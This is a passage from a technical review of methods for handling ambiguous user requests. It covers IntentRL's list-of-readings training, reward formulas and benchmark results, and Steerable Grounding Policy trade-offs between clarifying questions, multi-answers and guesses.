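Reward models can exaggerate or reverse these preferences. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested several reward models on school mathematics problems, whose solutions can be made longer or shorter without changing the answer. An older model favoured wordy solutions, while some of the newest penalized them. Preference training can therefore no longer be assumed to make replies longer, let alone to produce more multi-answers.

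Penalizing length directly has side effects. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a small Llama model with a reward model and subtracted points for each token. The replies became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open-ended trivia questions correctly. Its multiple-choice accuracy did not change. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor accuracy, so the penalty was responsible. Lamparth and colleagues did not count how many readings the replies covered, but a short, confident reply to an ambiguous question is likely to be a best guess at the intended reading.

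## IntentRL: training a model to list readings with their answers

For IntentRL, Saparina and Lapata used reinforcement learning, or training with rewards, to teach a small language model to answer every plausible reading of a request in a single reply. The program that computes the rewards needs only the correct answers to each request, so nobody has to write out the readings or a clarifying question, which would cost much more.

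### Outputs that cannot be merged

IntentRL writes a numbered list of interpretation-answer pairs because Saparina and Lapata think paragraphs like those in ASQA can overwhelm users and are hard for other programs to use. A program that needs the director of the 1932 Scarface can take the name from a labelled list, but in a paragraph it has to work out which name belongs to which film.

Some answers also contradict each other, so a single table can't combine them. When a user asks a database for horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget, a horror film that cost 50M belongs in the results only if the budget applies just to the thrillers.

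Different readings of a question may produce results with different columns. "What activities does each gym offer?" can mean the activities that all the gyms have in common, or a list of gyms with the activities at each. A system that answers in SQL, the standard language for database queries, has no natural way to combine these into one query.

Merging the readings works for some requests. If a jobs database stores both a minimum and a preferred number of years of experience, a request for the "required experience" is ambiguous, but one query can return both columns. Saparina and Lapata list that combined query as a third reading.

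### How the rewards work

The instructions tell the model to think through the request and then write up to five readings, each with its answer, or one if the request is clear. The model writes these pairs one after another, so each pair depends on the ones before it. Saparina and Lapata expect this to encourage the model to add readings that aren't already on the list.

To score a reply, a program compares each of its answers with each correct answer and gives every combination a similarity between 0 and 1. Two SQL queries have a similarity of 1 if they return the same results and 0 if they don't. For text, the similarity is the word-level F1. The program then matches the answers one to one, choosing the matches with the highest total similarity, so the model can't earn credit twice by repeating a correct answer. Ambiguous requests earn a recall reward and clear requests a precision reward:

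recall reward = (total similarity of the matched answers) / (number of correct answers)

precision reward = (total similarity of the matched answers) / (number of answers in the reply)

The film request has two correct queries, while a clear version, such as "Show horror films and thrillers that each had a 20M budget", has only one. The table shows what three replies would earn.

| Queries in the reply | Ambiguous request (recall) | Clear request (precision) |
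|---|---|---|
| Budget applies to both genres | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| Budget applies to both; budget applies only to thrillers | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| The same two queries and three wrong ones | 2/2 | 1/5 |

The model has to judge for itself whether a request is ambiguous. Suppose it can write both queries and thinks there is a probability *p* that the request has both readings, and otherwise only the one in which the budget applies to both genres. Its expected rewards are:

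one query: *p* × 1/2 + (1 − *p*) × 1 = 1 − *p*/2

two queries: *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 1/2 = 1/2 + *p*/2

Listing both is better whenever *p* is above one half, so the mix of training examples matters. Saparina and Lapata repeated the ambiguous examples until they outnumbered the clear ones three to one, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds apart would do best by listing both.

The reward for text answers also depends on their wording. For example, a passage about the singer Hilary Duff mentions her husband, Mike Comrie, and her son, Luca, and the user asks "What is his name?" If the model answers "Mike Comrie" and "His name is Luca", the similarities are 1 and 0.4, because only one of the four words in the second answer is in the correct answer, and the recall reward is 0.7. The reward would have been 1 if the second answer were just "Luca", so the model learns to keep its answers short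 as well as to cover both people.

During training, the model writes 16 replies to each request. The method compares each reward with the average for the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If 12 of the 16 replies to the film request contain one correct query and earn 0.5, and the other 4 contain both and earn 1, the average reward is 0.625. The advantages are −0.58 for the incomplete replies and 1.73 for the complete ones, so training makes the complete replies more probable. If all 16 replies earn the same reward, the method skips the request because comparing them provides no training signal.

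### Results on three datasets

Saparina and Lapata started from Qwen3 4B, an open model with four billion parameters, and trained one version for each of two datasets. Abg-CoQA contains follow-up questions about short passages, and its test set has 123 ambiguous questions and 932 clear ones. Ambrosia contains database requests, and its test set has 131 ambiguous requests and 309 clear ones. In *AMBROSIA*, Saparina and Lapata (2024) generated the databases from scratch so that the ambiguous requests stay ambiguous even to someone who can see the database. The Ambrosia version of IntentRL was also tested on AmbiQT, a separate collection of 1,954 ambiguous database requests.

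The table shows full coverage on the ambiguous requests. The prompted models received the same instructions as IntentRL but no training, and the fine-tuned model learned to copy the correct answers.

| Model | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia | AmbiQT (unseen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompted | 45.5% | 3.8% | 9.3% |
| Qwen3 235B, prompted | 45.5% | 18.3% | 38.2% |
| Qwen3 235B with long reasoning, prompted | 50.4% | 12.2% | 38.1% |
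| Qwen3 4B, fine-tuned | 20.3% | 66.4% | 21.9% |
| IntentRL (4B) | 61.0% | 74.1% | 49.1% |

IntentRL did best on all three datasets, although its lead on Abg-CoQA is smaller than it appears in the table. The large reasoning model reached 55.3% there when told to give answers without interpretations, which put it seven questions behind IntentRL on a set of only 123 ambiguous questions.

IntentRL far outperformed even commercial models on Ambrosia. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave all the correct queries for at most 16.0% of ambiguous requests, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 14.5%. GPT-5.4 could write the SQL, since it found the correct query for over 80% of clear requests at the same setting. Saparina and Lapata conclude that handling ambiguity requires targeted training rather than a larger model.

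That conclusion is probably too strong. Training on Ambrosia also teaches a model which readings and columns count as correct in that dataset, and the commercial models were not trained on it. On AmbiQT, which IntentRL was not trained on, its lead over the prompted 235B model shrinks from 55.8 points to 10.9. That lead is still impressive for a much smaller model. IntentRL's scores on general tests of mathematics and knowledge barely changed after training.

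All of these requests come with a passage or a database. A question such as "Who directed Scarface?" usually comes with neither, so the model has to know the facts or look them up. When Saparina and Lapata tested the models on AmbigQA without documents, IntentRL had an F1 of only 13.6 on ambiguous questions, compared with 11.2 for the fine-tuned model. They attribute the low scores to missing knowledge and suggest combining the method with a search system. So far, the evidence is that training helps a model find the readings when it is given the relevant material.

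### Do the interpretations fit the answers?

The rewards check only the answers, so the model could earn full reward with useless interpretations. To test the interpretations, Saparina and Lapata took 30 ambiguous examples from each dataset, with 172 interpretation-answer pairs in total. Three people judged whether each interpretation explained its answer. They said yes in 90.0% of judgements on Abg-CoQA and 91.7% on Ambrosia. They did not judge whether the answer was correct, so a wrong answer could still pass.

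IntentRL's actual reply to a version of the film request shows how the labels can fail.

| Interpretation, shortened | What its query returns |
|---|---|
| 1. Horror and thriller films with a 20M budget, in a single table | All horror films, and thrillers with that budget |
| 2. Films that are both horror and thriller, with that budget | Nothing |
| 3. Horror and thriller films with that budget, combined | Films of either genre with that budget |
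| 4. Films of either genre with that budget | All horror films, and thrillers with that budget |
| 5. Horror and thriller films with that budget, titles only | Films of either genre with that budget |

Both correct results appear, so the recall reward should be 2/2. But no interpretation states that the budget applies only to the thrillers. Queries 1 and 4 apply it that way because they lack brackets and SQL evaluates "and" before "or". A user who wanted every horror film would have no reason to pick either of them. Query 2 returns nothing because it looks for a single genre entry that is both horror and thriller.

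Saparina and Lapata point out that a program could remove the repeats by comparing the results. That would leave three queries here, but it wouldn't correct the labels. They also found interpretations as vague as "The question is ambiguous", and sensible interpretations with wrong answers.

Leaving out the interpretations hardly affects coverage. A version of IntentRL that gave only answers reached 61.8% on Abg-CoQA and 71.8% on Ambrosia. The reason to include interpretations is therefore to help the reader, who would otherwise have to work out how several SQL queries differ.

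### Why separate samples miss readings

A simpler way to collect several answers is to ask an untrained model the same question several times. If a model considered two readings equally likely, five samples would include both 94% of the time (1 − 2 × 0.5⁵), and ten would almost always include both. Saparina and Lapata tried this with Qwen3 4B and measured full coverage.

| Method | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
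|---|---|---|
| One answer | 10.6% | 0.0% |
| 5 separate samples | 17.9% | 0.0% |
| 10 separate samples | 18.7% | 0.0% |
| One reply with up to five answers | 35.8% | 2.3% |

The model kept giving the same reading, and it never asked a clarifying question or mentioned that the request was ambiguous. Repeated sampling can reveal a model's uncertainty, but this model mostly wasn't uncertain. Each sample starts afresh, so nothing steers the tenth away from the reading in the first nine. When the model writes a list, the earlier answers are part of the text it continues, so they can steer it toward a different reading.

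The sampling settings may have made the problem worse. At each step, the program sampled only from the most likely words that together made up 80% of the probability. If the opening word of one reading has more than 80% of the probability, the other reading can't appear, no matter how many samples the program draws. Saparina and Lapata used the settings that Qwen's developers recommend and acknowledge that a more sophisticated search might find more readings. Zhang and colleagues likewise gained very little from collecting 20 sampled answers.

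### The price of full coverage

On clear questions in Abg-CoQA, IntentRL's precision was only 40.7%. Its replies contained the right answer 90.9% of the time, so they must have included roughly 2.2 answers on average (0.909/0.407) when one was enough. About 88% of the test questions are clear, so users would often have to read answers they didn't need.

The model already had this habit when it was only prompted, with a precision of 40.6%, and training with the precision reward didn't remove it. On Ambrosia, however, precision on clear requests rose from 18.8% to 74.7%, perhaps because comparing query results gives a more exact reward than counting shared words.

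Saparina and Lapata also trained versions on the original mix of examples, without repeating the ambiguous ones.

| Dataset and training mix | Full coverage, ambiguous | Precision, clear | Recall, clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abg-CoQA, three to one | 61.0% | 40.7% | 90.9% |
| Abg-CoQA, original mix | 15.5% | 82.1% | 82.1% |
| Ambrosia, three to one | 74.1% | 74.7% | 88.7% |
| Ambrosia, original mix | 9.2% | 81.7% | 84.5% |

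With the original mix, the model went back to giving one answer almost every time, as the calculation of expected rewards would predict. The three-to-one mix is clearly worth using on Ambrosia, where it raises coverage by 65 points and lowers precision by 7. On Abg-CoQA, it raises coverage by 45.5 points but lowers precision by 41.4, and the loss falls on the much larger group of clear questions. A milder ratio might suit that dataset better.

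On clear Abg-CoQA questions, the model that lists more answers includes the right one 8.8 points more often, since it has several tries. But the user then has to work out which answer is right, and the interpretations may not help if the question had only one reading.

Some of the answers counted as unneeded may be valid. In one Abg-CoQA conversation about Silesia, a region of Central Europe, the user has already heard about Bohemia and asks "What other state ruled it?" IntentRL listed five states from the passage, including Greater Moravia and the Austrian Habsburg Monarchy. The dataset labels the question ambiguous, but by Lee and colleagues' test it has one reading and several correct answers. If clear questions are labeled as loosely, the model's precision is higher than 40.7%.

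Saparina and Lapata argue that in safety-critical uses, listing too many plausible readings is better than silently guessing one that may be wrong. That is reasonable when a missed reading could do serious harm and someone will check the list, but it is less convincing for a follow-up question about a story.

### Comparison with ACT

Saparina and Lapata compare IntentRL with ACT, a method that trains a model to choose between asking and answering. In *Learning to Clarify*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) built ACT's training data by pairing each good response with one that makes the opposite choice. During training, the model also writes its own responses. If it chooses correctly, a simulated user continues the conversation, and the final answer determines whether the response counts as good or bad.

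IntentRL scored 83.0 on Abg-CoQA and ACT scored 75.1, measured by how close their answers were in meaning to the correct ones. The two systems differ in too many other ways for this gap to support Saparina and Lapata's conclusion that listing the readings is more effective than clarifying over several turns. ACT's score comes from Zephyr 7B, an older model that Chen and colleagues tuned on only 250 conversations. In the same test, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 77.5 with ten examples in its prompt and no further training, so the choice of model alone can matter more than ACT's training.

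The score is also a poor measure of how models handle ambiguity, because it averages over the whole test set, where about 88% of questions are clear. A model that never asked anything would choose correctly about 88% of the time, while ACT did so 86.2% of the time. The comparison therefore mostly measures how well two different models answer clear questions about a passage.

*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) is more careful with the same kind of evidence. It presents ACT's published scores only as context for its own system, CIGAsk, because the base models and test procedures differ.

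### Comparison with a clarification pipeline

Saparina and Lapata's other comparison uses the same small model both to list answers and to ask for clarification. In the clarification pipeline, the model first lists interpretations with possible answers, then uses them to write an open clarifying question. A larger model, Qwen3 235B, simulates the users by writing every reply they might give. The small model then answers each reply, and a program pools the answers and scores them as it would a list. The table shows full coverage on ambiguous requests.

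| Who lists the readings | Who asks and answers | Abg-CoQA | Ambrosia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Untrained model | 36.6% | 8.4% |
| Untrained model | Untrained model | 41.5% | 6.1% |
| IntentRL | Untrained model | 52.9% | 59.5% |
| IntentRL | IntentRL | 55.3% | 63.4% |
| Untrained model | No question, list only | 45.5% | 3.8% |
| IntentRL | No question, list only | 61.0% | 74.1% |

IntentRL's own list beats the best pipeline on both datasets, by 7 questions out of 123 on Abg-CoQA and 14 out of 131 on Ambrosia. The table also shows that good interpretations make clarifying questions much more useful. With IntentRL's interpretations, the untrained model's coverage on Ambrosia rises from 8.4% to 59.5%.

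But IntentRL had been trained to list readings with their answers, and no model in the test had been trained to ask clarifying questions. Without training in either, listing does better on Abg-CoQA and asking does better on Ambrosia. Saparina and Lapata say that their pipeline is simplified and that the same method could train a model to write clarifying questions.

CIGAsk gives some idea of how much such training can do. Li and colleagues reward a clarifying question according to how much the user's reply helps a fixed copy of the model predict the correct answer:

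value of the question = log P(correct answer, with the reply) − log P(correct answer, without the reply)

If the reply "the 1983 one" raises the probability of "Brian De Palma" from 0.5 to 0.9, the clarifying question has a value of 0.59. A clarifying question whose reply changes nothing has a value of 0. The model also receives a bonus for asking about an ambiguous question and a penalty for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one.

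Li and colleagues tested this on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables. When Qwen2.5 7B was only prompted to ask when necessary, it asked for clarification on 33% of ambiguous questions and 41% of clear ones. After training, those rates were 87% and 26%, and the F1 of its final answers rose from 48.1 to 79.5. GPT-4o simulated the users and was given each user's intended meaning, so real conversations may go less smoothly. Still, a clarification pipeline that hasn't been trained to ask questions is a weak baseline.

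Saparina and Lapata found that the user simulator sometimes left out a plausible reply, which lowers the pipeline's coverage. Real users can't make that mistake, because they only reply for themselves, but they may give vaguer replies. In the Hilary Duff example, a user who is asked "Do you mean the child?" may say "no", which is enough to identify the person if there are two candidates but not if there are five.

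Full coverage is also a harsh way to score a conversation, because each real user needs only one answer. Recall is closer to the share of users who get the answer they need. The best pipeline's recall is 73.1% on Abg-CoQA and 76.2% on Ambrosia, compared with 78.1% and 82.4% for IntentRL's lists, so the gaps shrink to about five and six points. The pipeline also gives each user just one answer, while nearly half of the answers in IntentRL's lists for ambiguous Abg-CoQA questions don't match a correct answer.

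Neither comparison includes the cost to the user of reading a list or replying to a question. Saparina and Lapata did not test which format people prefer, and they expect the preference to depend on the task and the person's expertise. (The workers in the CAmbigNQ study mostly preferred a clarifying question, though the list they saw was clumsy.)

### Letting the user pick a reading

Saparina and Lapata think the best practical approach is probably a hybrid, in which the user picks one of the listed readings or types a different one. For the film request, the options would be "budget applies to both genres" and "budget applies only to thrillers", and the system could have both queries ready to run. A user who wanted something else, such as films that cost at most 20 million, could type that.

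The free reply also helps with requests that have more than five readings. The options help people who haven't seen the passage or the database and may find an open clarifying question hard to answer. Someone who doesn't know that the jobs database has two columns for experience can still choose between "minimum" and "preferred" when shown both.

However, the options take effort to read. *PAQA* (2024), which introduces another dataset of clarifying questions, warns that listing every interpretation in one question increases users' mental load and suggests that several simpler questions may be better, but it doesn't test this. Options make more sense when the answers are long, such as SQL queries or letters, than when they are two short names, because the user can choose from the labels and open only one answer.

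### When only one reading can be carried out

Multiple answers suit work that the user can inspect and discard. For example, a system can run two read-only database queries or draft two versions of an email, and the unwanted result does no harm. Saparina and Lapata suggest that software agents could follow several interpretations in parallel, which should be safe as long as each interpretation has its own copy of the files.

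Acting on every reading doesn't work for actions that can happen only once. If the request is "Delete horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget", running both queries deletes every horror film, including expensive ones the user may have wanted to keep. If a system sends both drafts of the email, the recipient gets the wrong one too. The system can still list the readings, but it has to wait for the user to choose, so the list becomes a clarifying question. Acting on a best guess is no safer, since nobody can undo a wrong one.

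Answering every reading can take too much time and computation to be practical, even when the unwanted answers are easy to discard. *IntentRL*, an unrelated paper with the same name, describes a way to train research agents to clarify what the user wants before they start. These agents search the web at length and write long reports, so each run takes a lot of time and computation. Covering five readings could take five runs, and the user would probably read only one of the reports.

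## Steerable Grounding Policy: choosing by the cost of turns and words

Saparina and Lapata compared lists with clarifying questions by the answers they produced, without measuring the burden either puts on the user. Berant and colleagues accounted for that burden by training one model, the Steerable Grounding Policy, to give a best guess, answer several readings or ask a clarifying question, depending on the penalties for words and extra turns that it receives with the user's question. A developer could set a high penalty on words for a voice assistant and on extra turns for a desktop chat window, and the same model should behave differently in each.

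### The reward

The prices are α, the points lost for each clarifying question, and β, the points lost for each word of the final answer:

reward = accuracy − α × (clarifying questions) − β × (words in the final answer)

Accuracy is the word-level F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, between the answer the simulated user reports and the correct answer for that user's hidden reading.

Suppose half of all users who ask "Who directed Scarface?" mean each film, and the assistant knows both directors. A single answer such as "Brian De Palma" takes three words. The multi-answer "Howard Hawks directed the 1932 film and Brian De Palma the 1983 remake" takes 13. If β is 0.7, the expected rewards are:

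best guess: 50 − 0.7 × 3 = 47.9

multi-answer: 100 − 0.7 × 13 = 90.9

asking first: 100 − α − 0.7 × 3 = 97.9 − α

When α is 20, asking scores 77.9, which is lower than the multi-answer's score. Lowering α to 2 raises the score for asking to 95.9, which is higher than the multi-answer's. The table shows the best reply for each pair of penalties on turns and words that Berant and colleagues used in training.

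| | β = 0.1 | β = 0.7 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0 | Ask (99.7) | Ask (97.9) | Ask (85.0) |
| α = 2 | Multi-answer (98.7) | Ask (95.9) | Ask (83.0) |
| α = 20 | Multi-answer (98.7) | Multi-answer (90.9) | Ask (65.0) |

The best guess never wins here, because asking raises accuracy by 50 points and costs at most 20.

The multi-answer and the clarifying question both reach full accuracy, so only their costs matter when choosing between them. If the multi-answer needs *m* more words than a single answer, it is better when

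β × *m* < α

A clarifying question therefore carries the same penalty as α/β words. That is about 29 words when α is 20 and β is 0.7, but only about 3 when α is 2. The Scarface multi-answer needs ten extra words, so it is better than asking in the first case but not in the second.

A similar rule shows whether a reading belongs in the list at all. Adding a reading that a share *p* of users have in mind raises expected accuracy by 100*p* points. If it takes *m* words, it is worth adding when

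100 × *p* > β × *m*

At ten words per reading and a β of 0.7, a reading is worth including only if more than 7% of users mean it. With a β of 0.1, the threshold falls to 1%. With a β of 5, it rises to 50%, which the second most likely reading can never exceed, so listing several readings is never better than guessing the most likely one.

### Many readings, or one that nearly everyone means

Each extra reading makes a multi-answer longer, while the penalty for asking a clarifying question stays the same. Suppose every further reading adds ten words, α is 20 and β is 0.7. With three equally likely readings, a multi-answer scores 83.9 and asking scores 77.9. With four, the multi-answer's score falls to 76.9, so asking is slightly better.

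Asking and listing can also work together. The first Harry Potter has four possible release dates, two for the book and two for the film. If α is 2, listing all four scores 76.9. Asking "The book or the film?" and then giving both dates for the one the user chooses scores 100 − 2 − 9.1, or 88.9.

Guessing the most likely reading is a better strategy when the readings are not equally likely. The next table shows the Scarface rewards for a β of 0.7 as the 1983 film becomes more popular.

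| Users who mean the 1983 film | Guess De Palma | Multi-answer | Ask, α = 2 | Ask, α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47.9 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 77.9 |
| 90% | 87.9 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 77.9 |
| 95% | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 77.9 |
| 99% | 96.9 | 90.9 | 95.9 | 77.9 |

Even when nine users in ten mean the 1983 film, including Hawks's film is barely worth the ten extra words. The decision to ask is much more sensitive to the penalty for asking, α. Guessing becomes better than asking once 80% of users mean the same film if α is 20, but only once 98% do if α is 2.

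### Learning from simulated conversations

The policy learns from conversations with a user simulator, which is given one reading of the question that the assistant can't see. The assistant sees α and β along with the question and any earlier clarification. Berant and colleagues used Gemma 2 9B, a small open Google model, as both the assistant and the user simulator, and allowed one clarifying question per conversation. The assistant therefore has four possible strategies, since it can ask or not and can then give one answer or several.

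A program generates 192 conversations for each question, drawing the penalties for turns and words at random from the nine pairs. This gives about five conversations for each combination of penalties and strategy. It averages each strategy's rewards over all the readings and picks the strategy with the highest average. For each reading, it then takes the best conversation that followed this strategy, and the assistant learns to imitate its own side of those conversations. The process runs three times, each time with the newly trained assistant.

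The averaging guards against lucky guesses. If the hidden reading is the 1983 film and β is 0.7, "Brian De Palma" gets a reward of 97.9, compared with 90.9 for a multi-answer, so a method that kept only the single best conversation would teach the assistant to guess. But the guess's average reward over both films is only 47.9. When Berant and colleagues left out the averaging and ran one round of training, the reward on ambiguous AmbigQA questions was −11.5 instead of 2.0.

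A filter may partly undo this safeguard. The program discards AmbigQA conversations whose accuracy is below 10 points, and in the published algorithm it does so before averaging. If a user means the 1932 film, the answer "Brian De Palma" gets zero accuracy, so the filter removes that conversation. If the 1932 reading then has no guesses left and drops out of the average, guessing still scores 97.9, the score for a correct guess. The filter removed 66% of AmbigQA conversations in the first round and 52% in the third, so its effect could be large.

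### Why asking and listing barely helped the untrained model

Berant and colleagues tested the method on AmbigQA questions, which the model had to answer from memory, and on PACIFIC, where the model could read the financial document containing the answer. They first removed AmbigQA questions where Gemini 2.0 Flash's ambiguity label differed from the annotators' label. The table shows results for ambiguous questions, with rewards averaged over the nine pairs of penalties for turns and words.

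| Strategy | AmbigQA F1 | AmbigQA reward | PACIFIC F1 | PACIFIC reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 14.3 | 1.3 | 52.3 | 42.4 |
| Always give a multi-answer | 15.7 | −46.5 | 54.6 | −21.4 |
| Always ask, then give one answer | 16.3 | −9.6 | 62.7 | 45.5 |
| Untrained model chooses | 16.2 | −34.5 | 55.3 | 11.5 |
| Trained policy chooses | 19.9 | 6.6 | 65.7 | 54.3 |

In the ideal Scarface case, asking or listing raises accuracy from 50 to 100. On AmbigQA, asking raised the untrained model's F1 by only 2.0 points and listing by 1.3.

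Missing knowledge is part of the reason. Even on unambiguous AmbigQA questions, Gemma's direct answers had an F1 of only 35.6. On PACIFIC, where Gemma could look up the answer, asking a clarifying question helped much more.

But gaps in Gemma's knowledge explain only part of its low score. If it could answer each reading as well as it answers unambiguous questions, perfect clarifying questions would bring its F1 to around 36, more than twice what it reached. Many of its clarifying questions evidently failed to separate the readings. When the user asked when Frontier took over Verizon in California, the untrained model asked whether they meant a specific year or a general timeframe. The user replied "a specific year", which didn't clarify the question, and the model answered 2009 instead of the correct date, 1 April 2016.

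Models also often answer incorrectly even after the user gives a helpful clarification. *Clarification Is Not Enough* measured how often small fine-tuned models answered ambiguous PACIFIC questions correctly after rightly deciding to ask for clarification. Llama 3 8B answered correctly 28% of the time and Qwen2.5 7B 18%.

The penalties in the training grid are large relative to these gains. Asking raises the reward on average only if α is below 2.0, so among the three values it clearly does so only when questions carry no penalty. The gap between F1 and reward implies that multi-answers average about 32 words, compared with about 7 for a guess. Even at the lowest β, the 25 extra words lose 2.5 points, which is more than the 1.3 points they gain. Individual questions can still be exceptions, and the policy has to learn to spot them.

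The untrained model didn't spot them. When it chose its own actions on AmbigQA, it asked in 67% of conversations on ambiguous questions and gave multi-answers in 64%, and it did much worse than it would have by always guessing. Telling it to estimate the reward of each action before choosing improved its reward only to −20.1. The worked examples in those instructions may have misled it, because they assume that asking or listing brings accuracy to 100, which is right for the ideal case but far above what this model could achieve.

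### What the trained policy learned

On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, the trained policy had both the highest F1 and the highest reward in the table. It asked a clarifying question in 40% of conversations and listed several answers in 18%. On PACIFIC, it also beat the best fixed strategy, which was to always ask, though it asked in only 43% of conversations. It asked and listed answers less often when questions were unambiguous, but it still asked for clarification on about 26% of those in AmbigQA and 21% in PACIFIC.

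Some of the improvement comes from writing better short answers. Berant and colleagues trained another version of Gemma only on its own best direct answers. On ambiguous AmbigQA questions, its reward was 3.6, almost halfway from the untrained model's reward for guessing to the full policy's. On unambiguous questions it reached 31.0, close to the full policy's 31.3. The benefit of learning when to ask or list therefore comes mainly from the ambiguous questions.

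The policy also learned to ask better clarifying questions. For the Frontier question, it asked whether the user meant the purchase of Verizon's landline business in California or some other takeover. The user confirmed the landline purchase, and the policy answered "April 1, 2017". This is still a year off, but it scores 67 out of 100 for accuracy because two of its three words match the correct date. Giving partial credit for matching words makes sense for names but not for dates.

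A worse assistant can also earn a higher reward. After one round, a version that learned only which action to choose, and not what to write, had an F1 of 6.8 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions, compared with 17.3 for the normal method. Its reward was still higher, at 4.5 against 2.0, because its lower penalties for questions and words outweighed its loss in accuracy. Few people would want that trade, which suggests that some of the penalties are too high.

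To see how much better the trained policy's choices could be, Berant and colleagues worked out afterwards which strategy had the highest average reward for each question and pair of penalties on turns and words. Always choosing that strategy would have raised the policy's reward to 15.8 on ambiguous AmbigQA questions and 65.2 on PACIFIC, with a multi-answer in only 11% and 14% of conversations, respectively. In the ideal Scarface case, a multi-answer is best at three of the nine pairs of penalties. The low rates therefore reflect the small model's long, incomplete lists as well as the penalties, and they are weak evidence of how often a stronger model should list answers.

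### How strongly it responds to the prices

The policy should ask less as α, the penalty on turns, rises and list less as β, the penalty on words, rises. The trained versions did both, including at values between those used in training. The untrained models' behavior either did not change with the penalties or, on AmbigQA, they listed more as β rose.

The response to β was weak, though. Results for two smaller models on PACIFIC show the pattern.

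| Trained model | Asks at α = 0 / 2 / 20 | Lists at β = 0.1 / 0.7 / 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% / 29% / 12% | 30% / 25% / 13% |
| Qwen 3 4B | 6% / 5% / 3% | 16% / 15% / 10% |

When β is 5, the penalty for 20 extra words is 100 points, the value of a perfect answer. Multi-answers should almost disappear, but both models still gave them in at least one conversation in ten. Across the table, the penalty per word rises fiftyfold, while Qwen's rate of multi-answers falls by only about a third.

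A model could also list less often overall but still list for the wrong questions, which these percentages wouldn't show. Berant and colleagues therefore checked, question by question, whether the model's usual strategy changed when the best strategy did. The main policy responded weakly to β on this test too. A developer who raises β, the penalty on words, can expect somewhat fewer lists, but can't rely on the policy to drop a particular list that is no longer worth its length.

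Berant and colleagues also tried Google's Gemini 3 Flash, a much stronger model that they did not train. It gave multi-answers 58 to 67% of the time, compared with 18% for the trained policy on ambiguous AmbigQA questions. Gemini probably listed answers more often than it should have at these costs. Knowing more answers gives a model better reason to list them, but even a perfect assistant would do so at only three of the nine pairs of costs in the Scarface case.

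### Are the readings equally likely?

The training method can use any probabilities for the readings, but AmbigQA and PACIFIC don't provide them, so Berant and colleagues treated all readings as equally likely. Ta and colleagues made the same assumption in their benchmark, where it is more reasonable because they left out questions with one dominant reading.

Srikanth, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *No Questions are Stupid, but some are Poorly Posed*, estimated how people's interpretations of questions are distributed. They took 500 questions from the Reddit forum r/NoStupidQuestions and used two language models to list the possible readings, about nine per question. They used another model to identify which readings each human reply addressed. They then weighted each reply by its upvotes and used a formula to convert the totals into probabilities.

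Some distributions are far from even. One of the eight readings of "What's with all the stop signs in the US?", about how well the signs work, has a probability of 0.98. For a question about why musicians announce a "UK and Europe" tour, three of the seven readings share all the probability. But the readings of "Can literature not be about humans?" are almost equally likely. The next table applies the reward to these questions with α = 20 and β = 0.7, assuming three-word answers and ten words for each further reading. Real answers would be much longer, so only the comparison between the last two columns matters.

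| Question | Estimated probabilities | Best reply if all readings were equal | Best reply with the estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs | 0.98 for one reading, 0.02 for another | Ask (77.9) | Guess (95.9) |
| "UK and Europe" tours | 0.58, 0.21, 0.21 | Ask (77.9) | List three readings (83.9) |
| Literature | 0.17 for five readings, 0.06 for two | Ask (77.9) | Ask (77.9) |

If all readings are assumed to be equally likely, the policy would ask a clarifying question in all three cases, but with the estimated probabilities, each type of reply would be best in one case. A policy trained on the equal-likelihood assumption could learn to ask users about meanings that hardly any of them have in mind.

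These probabilities are poor estimates of the share of users who intend each reading, because they rest on so few votes. The formula, called a softmax, makes a reading 2.7 times as probable for every extra upvote. A lead of four upvotes therefore gives odds of about 55 to 1, roughly the odds for the stop-sign question. The 0.58 and 0.21 for the tour question reflect a difference of one upvote. The numbers do show that people sometimes agree on a reading and sometimes don't.

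They also describe the people who answered, who may have misunderstood the asker. When someone asked "Are chiropractors considered doctors?", one reply covered two readings, chiropractors' training and whether to use the title, but the asker wanted to know whether chiropractors can prescribe medicines. Srikanth and colleagues deliberately chose many exchanges that went wrong like this, so their sample doesn't show how common they are.

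The same study suggests that Gemini's preference for lists is typical of language models. On average, a single human reply addressed 44% of a question's readings, while replies from 12 models addressed 77%, despite instructions to use at most five sentences.

### Perfect users and free questions

Real users, unlike the simulated one, may misread a list or not know which label applies. If a share *r* of users find their answer, the Scarface multi-answer earns 100*r* − 9.1. With an α of 20, it beats asking only if *r* is above 0.87. A share that high seems likely for two films labelled by year, but less likely for the database queries in IntentRL's lists, whose labels sometimes described the wrong query.

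Simulated users are also unusually good at replying to clarifying questions. Ta and colleagues tested the effect of worse replies. When simulated users were vague, the reward for Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Flash fell from 0.57 to 0.43 out of 1, and when they contradicted themselves, it fell to 0.40. The model needed about twice as many turns and still identified the right reading less often. Llama 4 Maverick's success rate barely changed, but it also needed more turns and earned less reward. Asking is therefore less useful when users reply unhelpfully.

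A more serious problem is that Berant and colleagues penalize only the words in the final answer, so a clarifying question incurs the same penalty however long it is. "Do you mean the 1932 film or the 1983 film?" takes ten words, as many as the multi-answer adds to a single answer. If each word in the question also lost 0.7 points, asking would earn 90.9 − α, compared with 90.9 for the multi-answer. Asking would then lose at any positive α, including 2, where it won before. With α at 2, a shorter question, "Which film do you mean?", would still win with 92.4, if the user knows the films well enough to answer it.

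The omission matters more when there are many readings, because a clarifying question that lists options has to name them all. Ta and colleagues avoid this omission by penalizing all the text the assistant writes in every turn.

Both rewards also penalize every word equally, which suits speech fairly well. On a screen, someone who sees their answer in the first line can ignore the rest, so the fifth reading in a well-ordered list may take most users almost no effort. But a long list could also put people off reading it at all. A single penalty per word can't represent either effect.

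### What a clarifying question is worth

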